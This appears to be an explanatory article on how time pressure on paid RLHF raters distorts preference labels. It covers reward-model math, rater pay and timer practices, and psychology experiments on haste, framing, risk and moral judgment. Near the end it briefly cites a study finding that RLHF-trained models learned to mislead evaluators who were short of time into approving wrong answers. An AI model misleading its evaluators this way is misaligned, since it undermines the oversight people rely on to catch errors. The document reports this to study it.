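# Feedback Given Under Time Pressure: Discard It, Model It or Correct It

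## Rushed feedback and three ways to treat it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Each such judgment, stored with the question and the two answers, is a preference label. The people who supply the labels, usually paid workers, are called raters or annotators.

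Raters often work in a hurry. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists time pressure among the conditions that shape preference labels, along with the instructions, the rater's culture and the ambiguity of the task. Time pressure here means any limit, penalty or pay rule that makes people answer sooner than they otherwise would. Labels given under such pressure are rushed, and all others are unhurried. A developer with rushed labels can discard them, keep them and model mathematically how haste affected them, or correct them toward what the same people would have said with time to think. Which option makes sense depends on how training uses the labels and how haste affected them.

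### From a choice to a trained chatbot

RLHF usually runs in three stages. The developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. That model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. A typical interface shows two answers side by side, with a scale running from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often reduce the scale to a plain A or B before training, and that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the one beside it.

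From these labels the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption that the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores. Written as a probability, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

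Bista sets an exercise in which responses A and B have scores of 3.0 and 1.2. The difference is 1.8 and $e^{-1.8}$ is about 0.165, so the probability that a rater chooses A is 1/1.165, or about 0.86. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Conversely, if 86 percent of raters choose A, the best-fitting scores differ by 1.8.

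Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.15 if the rater picked A and 1.95 if the rater picked B. A mistaken click on a clear pair therefore adds about thirteen times as much penalty as a correct one, and it pulls the two scores together.

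In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting model. Without it, training tends to produce answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Raters don't need to take part in this stage. If their earlier labels don't reflect what people want, the chatbot is trained toward those errors.

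### Three reasons for a short response time

Response time is how long a person took to answer, whether or not there was a deadline. It may not be enough to identify rushed labels, since three raters could each choose answer A after nine seconds without all of them having been rushed.

One rater was comparing two 400-word answers about whether to repay a student loan before saving for a house, on a platform that closes each item after ten seconds. The rater read each answer's opening paragraph and chose the answer with the better one. Given two minutes, the same person might have noticed that answer A gets the interest calculation wrong.

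Another comparison had no time limit. The question asked for the capital of Australia. Answer A said Canberra and answer B said Sydney. Nine seconds was enough time to choose between them, and an hour would not have changed the choice.

The last rater had no time limit either, and had clicked on the left-hand answer forty times in a row while watching a film.

The log has the same entry, "A, nine seconds," for all three labels. But the Canberra label is about as good as a preference label gets, the film-watcher's label holds no information about the answers, and the student-loan label reflects a judgment of only part of the text. The causes can also overlap. If the Canberra question had had a ten-second limit, its label would have been rushed by definition, but the limit would not have changed the label.

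In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) examined the habit of inferring that a choice was intuitive because it was quick. In one dataset, 41 people each made 216 choices between 25 dollars now and a larger sum later. Over the full set, which balanced the two kinds of option fairly, choices of the immediate money took 1,169 milliseconds and choices of the later money took 1,229, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers then kept only the questions on which the immediate money was especially attractive. In this subset, the immediate choices were reliably faster, at 1,152 milliseconds against 1,257, which could be misread as evidence that impatience is intuitive. The difference appeared because the mix of easy and hard questions had changed, not because the people had answered differently. Once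 the analysis accounted for how far apart the two options were in value for each person, the type of choice had no detectable effect on response time.

Time pressure can also arise when nobody sets a timer. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, separate response times that people choose freely from those that an experimenter constrains, but note that the line is blurred in practice. A recruitment notice that gives the expected length of a session suggests a pace, and so does having to wait for the slowest participant before anyone gets paid. They also note that very long times can come from people who are bored and barely trying, so a slow label isn't necessarily a careful one.

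Annotators also differ in their usual speed, and longer texts should take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method that uses response times to train reward models, therefore compares times only within one annotator's work and among texts of similar length. This grouping made very little difference on its test dataset, perhaps because annotators skim long texts. Many developers could not make these comparisons because, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the standard preference datasets do not yet log response times.

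### What haste does to a judgment

People who answer faster make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its first demonstration in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that accuracy varied in an orderly way with the time they took. The usual explanation is that a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. Someone who settles for less evidence finishes sooner, but the noise has less time to average out. The drift-diffusion model is one mathematical version of this explanation, with a boundary for each option.

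Incentives partly determine how much evidence a person waits for. In an experiment Heitz describes, Fitts gave people one point for a fast correct answer and took one away for a slow wrong one. In the speed condition, a slow correct answer lost half a point and a fast wrong one lost a tenth. In the accuracy condition, he swapped those two penalties. Changing the penalties was enough to move people along the speed-accuracy trade-off, without instructions to hurry. Such incentives count as time pressure in the sense above, even though there is no deadline.

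On hard items, hurried people judge less well even when they are trying rather than guessing. Early researchers proposed that haste only mixes random guesses into otherwise careful work, and Yellott's data from an easy color task fitted this proposal. Swensson then used a harder task, judging which of two rectangles was longer, and set aside the trials that looked like guesses. In the remaining trials, accuracy still rose with time. A developer who removed every guess from a dataset would therefore still leave some effects of haste.

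Judgments about lines and rectangles have a correct answer, but there often isn't one when someone compares two chatbot answers. The natural standard is then what the same person would have said without hurry. Relative to that standard, haste can have two quite different effects.

Attenuation means that haste makes choices noisier, so preferences look weaker but keep the same direction. For the pair in the exercise, 86 percent of unhurried raters choose A. If a deadline turns three labels in ten into coin tosses, the share choosing A falls to 75 percent and the score difference that fits the labels shrinks from 1.8 to 1.1, but A still scores higher.

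A directional shift means that haste moves choices toward one kind of option. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure take in less information and attend to only some features of the options. A rater can quickly take in a chatbot answer's length, formatting and opening lines, all of which Lambert lists as known sources of bias in preference data. A deadline therefore plausibly favors the long and tidy answer over the short and correct one. If 55 percent of unhurried raters choose the short answer but only 45 percent of rushed raters do, the score difference goes from 0.2 in favor of the short answer to 0.2 against it.

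More labels reduce the noise. The share choosing A has a standard error of up to five percentage points with 100 labels on a pair, and up to half a point with 10,000. In the attenuated case, the estimate converges on 75 percent rather than 86, so it ranks the answers correctly but understates the preference. This does limited harm if haste shrinks every score difference by the same factor, because training on the shrunken scores then has the same effect as training on the true ones with a stronger penalty for drift. In the shifted case, the estimate converges on 45 percent, and the developer becomes very confident in the wrong ranking.

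Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same arithmetic for a different cause, the strain that distressing material may put on raters. They offer a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and did not measure the effect of deadlines, but the algebra is the same whatever the cause. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from affected raters, and the effect moves their probability of choosing A by $\delta$, the overall share choosing A moves by $f\delta$, however many labels there are. With one label in five affected and a move of 15 percentage points toward A, a pair that should split evenly splits 53 to 47, and the fitted score difference is 0.12 instead of zero. The last stage of training divides scores by the penalty strength $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the ideal trained chatbot would favor A over B by odds about 3.3 times what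 they should be.

Even ordinary noise averages out more slowly when raters share their working conditions. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. A timer applied to a whole workforce could plausibly create such a correlation.

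### Discarding, modeling and correcting

Discarding means removing labels or annotators from the data by a rule. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, did this in a typical way. It excluded incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behavior, which removed 151 of 972 judgments. Discarding assumes that the remaining labels give the same picture that unhurried versions of all the labels would have given. A rule that drops every label under ten seconds breaks this assumption on questions like the Canberra one, because it removes clear preferences along with careless clicks (selection bias). A strict deadline can have the same effect without any rule, if the raters who miss it differ from those who meet it. Discarding can also change the results considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*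 (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Modeling means keeping the labels and representing in the learning method how haste affected them. In the attenuation example, a developer could write the observed share as 0.7 times the unhurried share plus 0.3 times one half. Solving for the unhurried share turns the observed 75 percent back into 86 percent, and the score difference back into 1.8. This assumes that the model of haste is right. If the developer believed that only one label in ten was a coin toss, the same calculation would return a difference of about 1.3. And if the three labels in ten leaned toward the longer answer instead of being coin tosses, the method would count that lean as genuine preference.

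Correcting rushed feedback means adjusting or replacing labels so that they estimate unhurried judgments. Developers usually do this with a calibration sample, a subset of items that people judge both with and without time pressure. If long answers win 53 percent of the rushed comparisons in the sample and 50 percent of the unhurried ones, the developer can subtract three percentage points from their win rate in the rest of the data. This method requires unhurried judgments that the developer trusts and sampled items that resemble the rest.

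A correction for haste is hard to trust because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. A rater who reverses a third of their choices between a rushed and an unhurried session may therefore be showing only ordinary inconsistency, so a correction has to compare how often raters choose each kind of answer across many rushed and unhurried labels. More time also doesn't guarantee a better judgment. If unhurried raters also favor long answers, a perfect correction for haste will keep that preference in the data.

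## Paid raters who work against a timer

Most public information about time limits in commercial rating comes from workers, unions and journalists. The fullest account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. Both groups want better conditions for these workers, and they found respondents through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints may be more likely to answer. The survey's percentages describe those 160 people rather than the whole workforce. The descriptions of how timers and pay work are more useful, partly because people outside the survey describe similar rules.

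### Expected times and pay

AI developers often hire raters through other companies, called vendors. Many vendors set an average estimated time (AET) for each task, and 69 percent of respondents had to meet one. More than half of these workers felt that AETs were often too short for them to do the task accurately. One fact-checker had five minutes per task. A former worker for the platform Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

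Raters who go over the limit may not be paid for the extra time. A rater at the vendor Telus gave the example of checking whether a YouTube video breaks the rules. The video may last three hours, but the task pays for only five minutes. Another Telus rater reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate the task pays about $1.17, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7 an hour. The first rater was partly guessing at how Telus calculates pay, but such a belief can hurry people even if it is wrong.

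Some tasks pay nothing after a cutoff. On certain Outlier projects, according to the former worker, a task expired after an hour and the worker lost the whole hour's pay. This rule puts little pressure on the first forty minutes and a lot on the last five, when any answer earns more than no answer. The logged response time could then be 59 minutes for a label that the rater rushed at the end, and a filter for fast answers would miss it. The same worker had two-hour tasks that paid only if the worker got an AI system to fail. Someone with ten minutes left on such a task has a reason to count a doubtful failure as a real one.

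Workers also respond to short limits by skipping tasks or escalating them. More than 60 percent of respondents did so at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33 percent did so frequently every week. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes an AI training job where the tools timed each task and gave it to someone else if the worker ran over. The job involved matching images, reviewing AI outputs and writing prompts. The account comes from one former worker and does not name the employer.

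Skipping and time-outs can change the data even if the time limit changes nobody's judgment. Suppose that 40 percent of raters would check a calculation and choose the short, correct answer, while 60 percent would skim and choose the long one. If half of the checkers run out of time and their tasks pass to new raters who behave the same way, the long answer gets 75 percent of the recorded labels instead of 60. The fitted score difference grows from 0.4 to 1.1. The developer has in effect discarded the slowest labels unintentionally, and may have no record of them.

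### Tighter limits and longer tasks

Raters have had short time limits for reading tasks since at least Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Bloomberg found that Bard's raters sometimes had as little as three minutes. One task showed them a user's question, an AI-generated answer, several AI-generated target sentences and the sources for those sentences. Google warned raters in its instructions that the AI-generated text might misrepresent the evidence, so a careful rater had to compare it with the sources.

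Some Google raters later had their time limits cut. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted Varsha Bansal's September 2025 investigation for the Guardian. One rater in it joined the vendor GlobalLogic in early 2024, and about six months later the limit on each of her tasks fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contained two such responses and she read 250 words a minute, reading alone would take four minutes. The time left for fact-checking and rating would then fall from 26 minutes to 11, a cut of more than half. Casilli is not a neutral source, since he is a sociologist who studies this kind of work, the article quotes him, and he had publicly urged the newspaper to investigate it.

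Competition between vendors may be one reason for tighter limits. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a manager had warned raters at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project.

Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that a Google spokesperson told the Guardian the ratings help Google measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." If so, these labels do not train a reward model, but they could still affect which system people use. One Telus rater described comparing the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side. If hurried raters favor the longer results and Google uses their ratings to choose a version, it may release the wordier one.

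Elsewhere, raters hurry because each task pays so little. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task across five platforms. To make five dollars an hour, she would have to finish a 5-cent task every 36 seconds or a 25-cent task every three minutes. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, replied that it pays at least the local minimum wage and, on distressing content, that workers can stop a task whenever they choose. Stopping does not help a worker who loses the pay for an unfinished task.

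Other work has become much slower. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes Katya, who worked for Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. She wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Developers pay for such lists because chatbots trained on simpler ratings had learned to sound clever but were still not reliable enough. Mercor cancelled the project within days. When it offered her another, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, she started on a Sunday evening at 45 minutes' notice and worked until she had to sleep. She had reason to hurry even without a timer, because she had learned that the work could end overnight.

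A rater can also get into trouble for being too fast. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some contractors on OpenAI projects check other contractors' work for signs that an AI wrote it, such as finishing very quickly. According to an internal document, they should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. That is sensible, since raters can finish quickly for reasons other than using a chatbot. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit the use of AI and that it removes anyone it catches.

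Another of Cox's sources, who has worked for several AI companies, admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Deliberate reversals do more damage than random choices. On a pair where 86 percent of careful raters would choose A, the share choosing A falls to 82 percent if one label in ten is random and to 79 percent if one in ten is deliberately reversed. Neither behavior is an effect of time pressure, so a method that treats all errors as the result of haste would model both incorrectly.

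### What a limit costs when there is a lot to read

Workers' complaints show that time limits feel too short, but not how many judgments the limits change. Questions with known answers help measure that. QuALITY, a reading test that Pang and colleagues published in 2021, has multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories, which take twenty minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Some people answered after reading the whole text, while others had far too little time to read it. If full readers get a question right and most timed readers get it wrong, skimming is not enough to answer it. Pang and colleagues used the time limit to find hard questions, but the same comparison also shows which labels a deadline would damage.

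Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, built on this test to see whether short arguments could help people who had no time to read the story. They reduced each question to the correct option and one tempting wrong option. A wrong option counted as tempting if at least three of five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the readers of the full story had named it the best wrong answer. Writers then argued for one of the options in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotes from the story as evidence.

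The main experiment had 194 judges, with three for each question. Judges could read the question for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. Starting it revealed the story and any supporting material. When the time ran out, the text disappeared and they had 30 more seconds to choose. Unanswered questions counted as wrong. Guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy.

| What judges saw | Median time | Accuracy: option tempted timed readers only | Accuracy: option tempted full readers only | Accuracy: option tempted both |
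|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 69 seconds | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotes | 54 seconds | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Quotes improved accuracy and saved time, but adding the arguments did not help further. Showing people in a rush the relevant evidence may therefore help them more than giving them a case for each side.

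The researchers also varied the limit in a pilot with a separate group of 55 judges. In the first round, all questions had a 60-second limit. Several judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so half the questions in the second round had 90 seconds. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120. Accuracy was only very slightly higher at 90 seconds than at 60, and slightly lower at 120 than at 90. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the limit made "virtually no difference" within this range.

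The pilot compared hurried judges with slightly less hurried ones, so it doesn't show that time is unimportant. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read about 5 percent of a story in 60 seconds and 10 percent in 120. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been too short, although they would then have expected more variation between workers. Similarly, if a developer raises a limit from three minutes to five and the labels don't change, five minutes may still be too short. To find out how the limit affects the labels, the developer needs some labels from people who had time to read everything.

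Pay may also have hurried the judges more than the timer did. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, which comes to $16.40 an hour for someone who takes 90 seconds and is right 65 percent of the time. If the same person could reach 75 percent by taking three minutes, they would earn only $9 an hour. Someone who guessed after 20 seconds could in principle make $63 an hour. To discourage guessing, the researchers made about one task in ten an easy test question and barred workers who scored below 60 percent on at least five of them. This removed only 6.2 percent of workers. The test questions catch people who aren't trying, but a judge who tries for 57 seconds and moves on will usually pass. In the main experiment, the median judge finished well before the 90 seconds were up, so a longer limit alone might not have slowed many people down.

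The judges also favored longer arguments. Relative to judges who saw only the story, each additional ten words raised the rate at which they chose an option by about 1.2 percentage points, and each additional quote raised it by 4.2 points. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so length did not indicate which answer was right. A consistent bias like this would worry a developer, but the experiment cannot show that haste caused it, because every judge had the same time limit.

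The table shows that judges who saw only the story did worst on the options that had tempted only the full readers. This surprised Parrish and colleagues, because these judges were doing nearly the same task as QuALITY's timed readers and should have struggled most with the options that had fooled those readers. The judges had more time and two options instead of four, which may have made it easier to search the text, but the researchers did not find this explanation compelling. The errors that people made under one time limit were a poor guide to the errors that others made under a somewhat looser one. A correction for haste may therefore need fresh calibration data whenever the limit or the task changes.

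These studies predate today's chatbots, and their judges answered questions that had known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is closer to chatbot training. It found that evaluators with limited time approved wrong answers more often after a model had gone through RLHF.

### If labels depend on the rater's state

A reward model normally treats every label as a noisy reading of one stable preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask what happens if the preference itself changes with the rater's state, by which they mean the rater's mood, attention and self-control while working. They let each answer's score depend on the state $s$, so that $r_A(s)$ is the score of answer A for a rater in that state. The share of labels that favor A is then an average over all the states in the data:

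$$\bar{P}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(s) - r_B(s))}}\right]$$

Their main concern is distress, but attention also depends on how much time a rater has. Suppose half the labels on a pair are unhurried, with a score difference of 1.8 in favor of A, and half are rushed, with a difference of 0.2 in favor of B. The shares choosing A are 86 and 45 percent, which average to 65.5 percent, and the reward model fits a difference of about 0.64 in favor of A. This matches neither group, and it differs from the average of their score differences, 0.8, because training averages the choices, not the scores.

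Collecting more labels does not remove a shift that many raters share, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality checks based on agreement will not remove it either. Such checks may make it worse. If a short time limit leads 70 percent of raters to pick the longer answer, a rater who reads to the end and picks the shorter one disagrees with the majority. A vendor that suspends raters for disagreeing too often would lose some of its most careful people.

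All of this is still a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing it. Most evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation, which involves screening violent or abusive material, and there is little direct evidence from preference rating. Nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgments correlate within a workplace. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict, for example, that raters who have seen more distressing material will increasingly prefer answers that offer unconditional emotional validation, but only companies with records of what each rater saw can test this.

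Outsiders can test some of the other predictions on public chatbots. One prediction is that the validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness and weakest on neutral questions. But this pattern would be weak evidence about raters, because a company might have designed its chatbot to respond that way.

Time pressure should be easier to audit than distress, because a vendor knows what limits it set and when. The audit plan includes looking for sudden changes in the labels around events such as new instructions or vendor policies, which would include a shorter timer. The cut from 30 minutes to 15 at GlobalLogic is an imperfect test case, because the guidance on specialized content changed at around the same time. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to pass on specialized content they lacked the expertise to judge, and in late 2024 it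 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A shift in the labels that autumn could have come from either change.

To isolate the effect of the time limit, a vendor could randomly assign raters either 15 or 30 minutes for the same pairs in the same weeks, and compare how often each group prefers the longer answer. It would also have to count the tasks that each group skipped or let expire, since the shorter limit could change the result by removing slow readers as well as by hurrying everyone else.

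## Gambles, frames and moral dilemmas judged against a clock

To isolate the effect of a deadline, a researcher has to assign how much time each person gets. This avoids the problem Krajbich and colleagues found with response times, that easy questions are overrepresented among fast answers. Psychologists have run many such experiments, mostly with gambles, consumer products and imaginary emergencies rather than chatbot answers, but the results can still show whether haste only adds noise or also biases judgments.

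A rough test can tell these apart. Noise alone moves the share of people choosing either of two options toward 50 percent, so a move away from 50 percent needs another explanation.

### The same outcome worded as a gain or a loss

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by wording alone. In one common task, a person starts with 60 yuan and chooses between a sure option and a gamble with a 25 percent chance of keeping all of it and a 75 percent chance of losing it all. The sure option is worded as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan." Both wordings leave the person with 15 yuan, which is also what the gamble pays on average, but people gamble more often when the sure option mentions a loss.

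Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, gave this task to 30 college students and had usable data from 26. Each student made 144 choices without a time limit and 144 with a one-second limit. Without a limit, they gambled on 36 percent of the gain-framed choices and 49 percent of the loss-framed ones. With one second, they gambled on 11 and 85 percent, so the gap between the frames grew from 13 points to 74. Both shares moved away from 50 percent, so random answering can't explain the change. The interaction between time and frame had an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.93, out of a maximum of 1.

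That effect is startlingly large, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Another analysis in the same paper implies that the unhurried students gambled on about 63 percent of loss-framed choices, not 49 percent, which would make their gap about 28 percentage points. The students played for points, not money. The instructions also asked the unhurried students to think carefully and the hurried students to be quick, and only the unhurried students saw what they had earned after each choice, so the two conditions differed in more than time.

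Gong and colleagues also tracked where the students looked. Without a time limit, the students' eyes rested on the gamble 5.7 times per choice and on the sure option 4.1 times. With a one-second limit, these counts fell to 2.3 and 2.7, so a larger share of their attention went to the sure option. The looking times are harder to interpret because, under the limit, they add up to about 1.1 seconds per choice, although the students answered after about 0.67 seconds on average and never had more than one second. The looking times therefore can't all come from the period before the choice.

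In a second experiment, with 24 usable participants, one option appeared half a second before the other. The same deadline no longer reliably enlarged the framing effect (p = 0.10). Instead, the order of the options mattered. Under the deadline, people in the loss frame gambled 71 percent of the time if the gamble appeared first and 53 percent if the sure option did. Without a deadline, the order effect across both frames combined was small and in the opposite direction.

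*Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson, 2021) provides better evidence on the cause, from a preregistered repeat of an earlier framing experiment with real money at stake. Of the 61 people who completed it, 45 had usable choices and 40 had usable eye-tracking data. A one-second limit reduced how often people gambled in the gain frame from 52 percent to 34 percent, but they still gambled 64 percent of the time in the loss frame. The framing effect doubled from 0.75 to 1.52 standard deviations, entirely because of the change in the gain frame.

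These people looked at the options almost five times per choice with unlimited time and about one and a half times under the limit. They decided after a single look on 54 percent of choices under the limit, compared with 12 percent without it. People who looked at only one option very often chose it. Colors in the display let them tell the options apart using peripheral vision, and in the gain frame the deadline raised the share of first looks that went to the sure option from 58 to 68 percent. If the first option they saw was worth a lot, they were less likely to look at the other, except when it was a sure loss.

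Many psychologists had read larger framing effects under time pressure as a sign that a fast, emotional system takes over when there is no time for slow reasoning. Roberts and colleagues argue that people in a hurry may instead simply see less, and choose sensibly where to look. This resembles the rater who read only the opening paragraph of each answer about the student loan. If something similar happens in rating, a hurried rater who finds answer A acceptable may never properly read answer B, and the direction of the shift in ratings would depend on which answer the interface shows first.

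Not every deadline enlarges the framing effect. In a pre-test with 40 people, reported in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, a four-second limit made no difference to it (p > 0.90). Four seconds may have been too long to hurry anyone, since students in Gong and colleagues' study took only two to two and a half seconds over similar choices without time pressure. But Roberts and colleagues cite several studies in which time pressure made framing effects smaller. They suggest that pressure strengthens the effect when information is presented in pictures and weakens it when people read text. Chatbot raters mostly read text, so a developer who assumed that time pressure always magnifies framing could correct the raters' labels in the wrong direction.

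Haste can also make people rely more on a default, the option that takes effect unless they change it. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found across four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, that short decision times gave a larger advantage to defaults in favor of action. This is a reason not to preselect an answer on a timed rating form.

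### Gambles that point both ways

Framing experiments change the wording of a choice but keep its outcomes the same. Research on whether time pressure makes people take more risks in general is much less clear-cut. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers with 65,574 respondents. Time pressure increased appetite for risk in 38.5 percent of the effects and reduced it in 61.5 percent.

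Some of the disagreement comes from how people learn about the risk. Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, gave 40 students written choices such as a sure dollar or a 20 percent chance of four dollars. Other choices involved real losses, such as a sure loss of one dollar or a 20 percent chance of losing four. Because people differ in speed, each student had a personal time limit, set so that a quarter of their practice answers would have been too slow. The average response time fell from 4.6 seconds to 2.7.

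The table shows how often people chose the gamble in this experiment and in the two framing experiments that used a one-second limit and showed both options at once.

| Experiment | People | Gains, unhurried | Gains, rushed | Losses, unhurried | Losses, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 26 | 36% | 11% | 49% | 85% |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | 52% | 34% | 64% | 64% |
| Wegier and Spaniol | 40 | 34% | 40% | 38% | 32% |

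In Wegier and Spaniol's data, the increase for gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09), and it moved toward 50 percent, so extra randomness could explain it. The decrease for losses was significant (p = 0.039) and moved away from 50 percent. This decrease is also the opposite of what Gong and colleagues found for choices worded as losses. In two experiments reported in *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) likewise found that time pressure had no effect on gambles for gains and made people more cautious about losses.

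Wegier and Spaniol then had a new group of 49 people learn about the gambles by sampling their outcomes instead of reading the odds. The rushed half spent about 10 seconds on each choice and the others about 17, but both groups took similar risks. Learning from experience may protect people from the effect of haste, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The shifts in the first experiment were only six points, and that experiment compared each student with themselves.

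Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, found the reverse pattern, with more risk-taking under pressure. Their 38 students chose between a box marked 10 and a box marked 50, then won or lost that amount with equal probability. They chose 50 most often with a one-second limit, less often with two seconds and least often with three. But the task description places the box marked 50 on the right, and all the students were right-handed, so a habit of pressing the right-hand key when hurried could produce the same results as a taste for risk. Raters who compare two answers side by side could have the same habit, and a platform can cancel out its effect by randomly swapping the answers' positions.

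Belli and colleagues found that the effect of time pressure on risk-taking depended on whether the outcome was framed as a gain or a loss, whether people read about the risk or experienced it, and whether the time limit was clear or ambiguous. A developer therefore can't look up a single figure for the effect and subtract it from the feedback.

### Killing one person to save several

Chatbot raters sometimes have to judge moral questions. Psychologists commonly study such judgments by describing an emergency in which killing one person would save several others, and asking whether doing so is right. A "yes" fits consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. A "no" fits deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would save more lives. The psychologist Joshua Greene theorizes that violence at close quarters triggers an emotional "no," and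 that people need time to reason their way past it. If he is right, a deadline should produce more "no" answers to dilemmas involving such violence.

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested whether time pressure changes moral judgments in 67 psychology students. After reading each dilemma, 33 of them had at most eight seconds to answer and 34 had to wait three minutes before answering. Everyone had up to 35 seconds to read, so the limit hurried only the judgment. The dilemmas with the most conflict were those in which someone physically harms an innocent person as a means of saving others, for instance by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. On these, 52 percent of rushed answers were "no," against 31 percent of unhurried ones. The difference was not significant when the harm was a side effect (21 percent against 26) or when the killing was less personal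 (42 against 35).

The move from 31 to 52 percent looks more like a directional shift in one kind of dilemma than like guessing. Guessing could in principle produce a figure close to 50, but nearly everyone would have had to guess on the lifeboat and similar dilemmas, while the same people under the same limit answered "no" to only 21 percent of the side-effect ones. In a second experiment, 80 students had no fixed times but were told either to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate. Answers to the high-conflict dilemmas again differed, with 50 percent "no" in the quick group and 32 percent in the deliberating group, but answers to the other dilemmas did not.

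A much larger study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), did not find the effect in experiments with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. One experiment compared time pressure with a forced delay, and another gave some people extra mental work while they decided. Neither time pressure nor the extra work affected moral judgments or charitable giving. The four dilemmas included the lifeboat and a footbridge from which a person can push a stranger to stop a runaway trolley, the kind of case in which Greene's theory predicts the largest effects.

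This was not an exact repeat of Suter and Hertwig's experiments, and only some of the 1,413 people faced a time limit. Tinghög and colleagues also mention an earlier series of experiments by Cummins and Cummins, with 508 people in total, in which less time did reduce the share of consequentialist judgments. Still, a small experiment is more likely to report a significant result if chance has exaggerated the effect, so the large null result deserves more weight than the two small positive ones. The null result would also make sense if both answers come to mind at once, as Gürçay and Baron have proposed, because there would then be no early "no" for a deadline to preserve.

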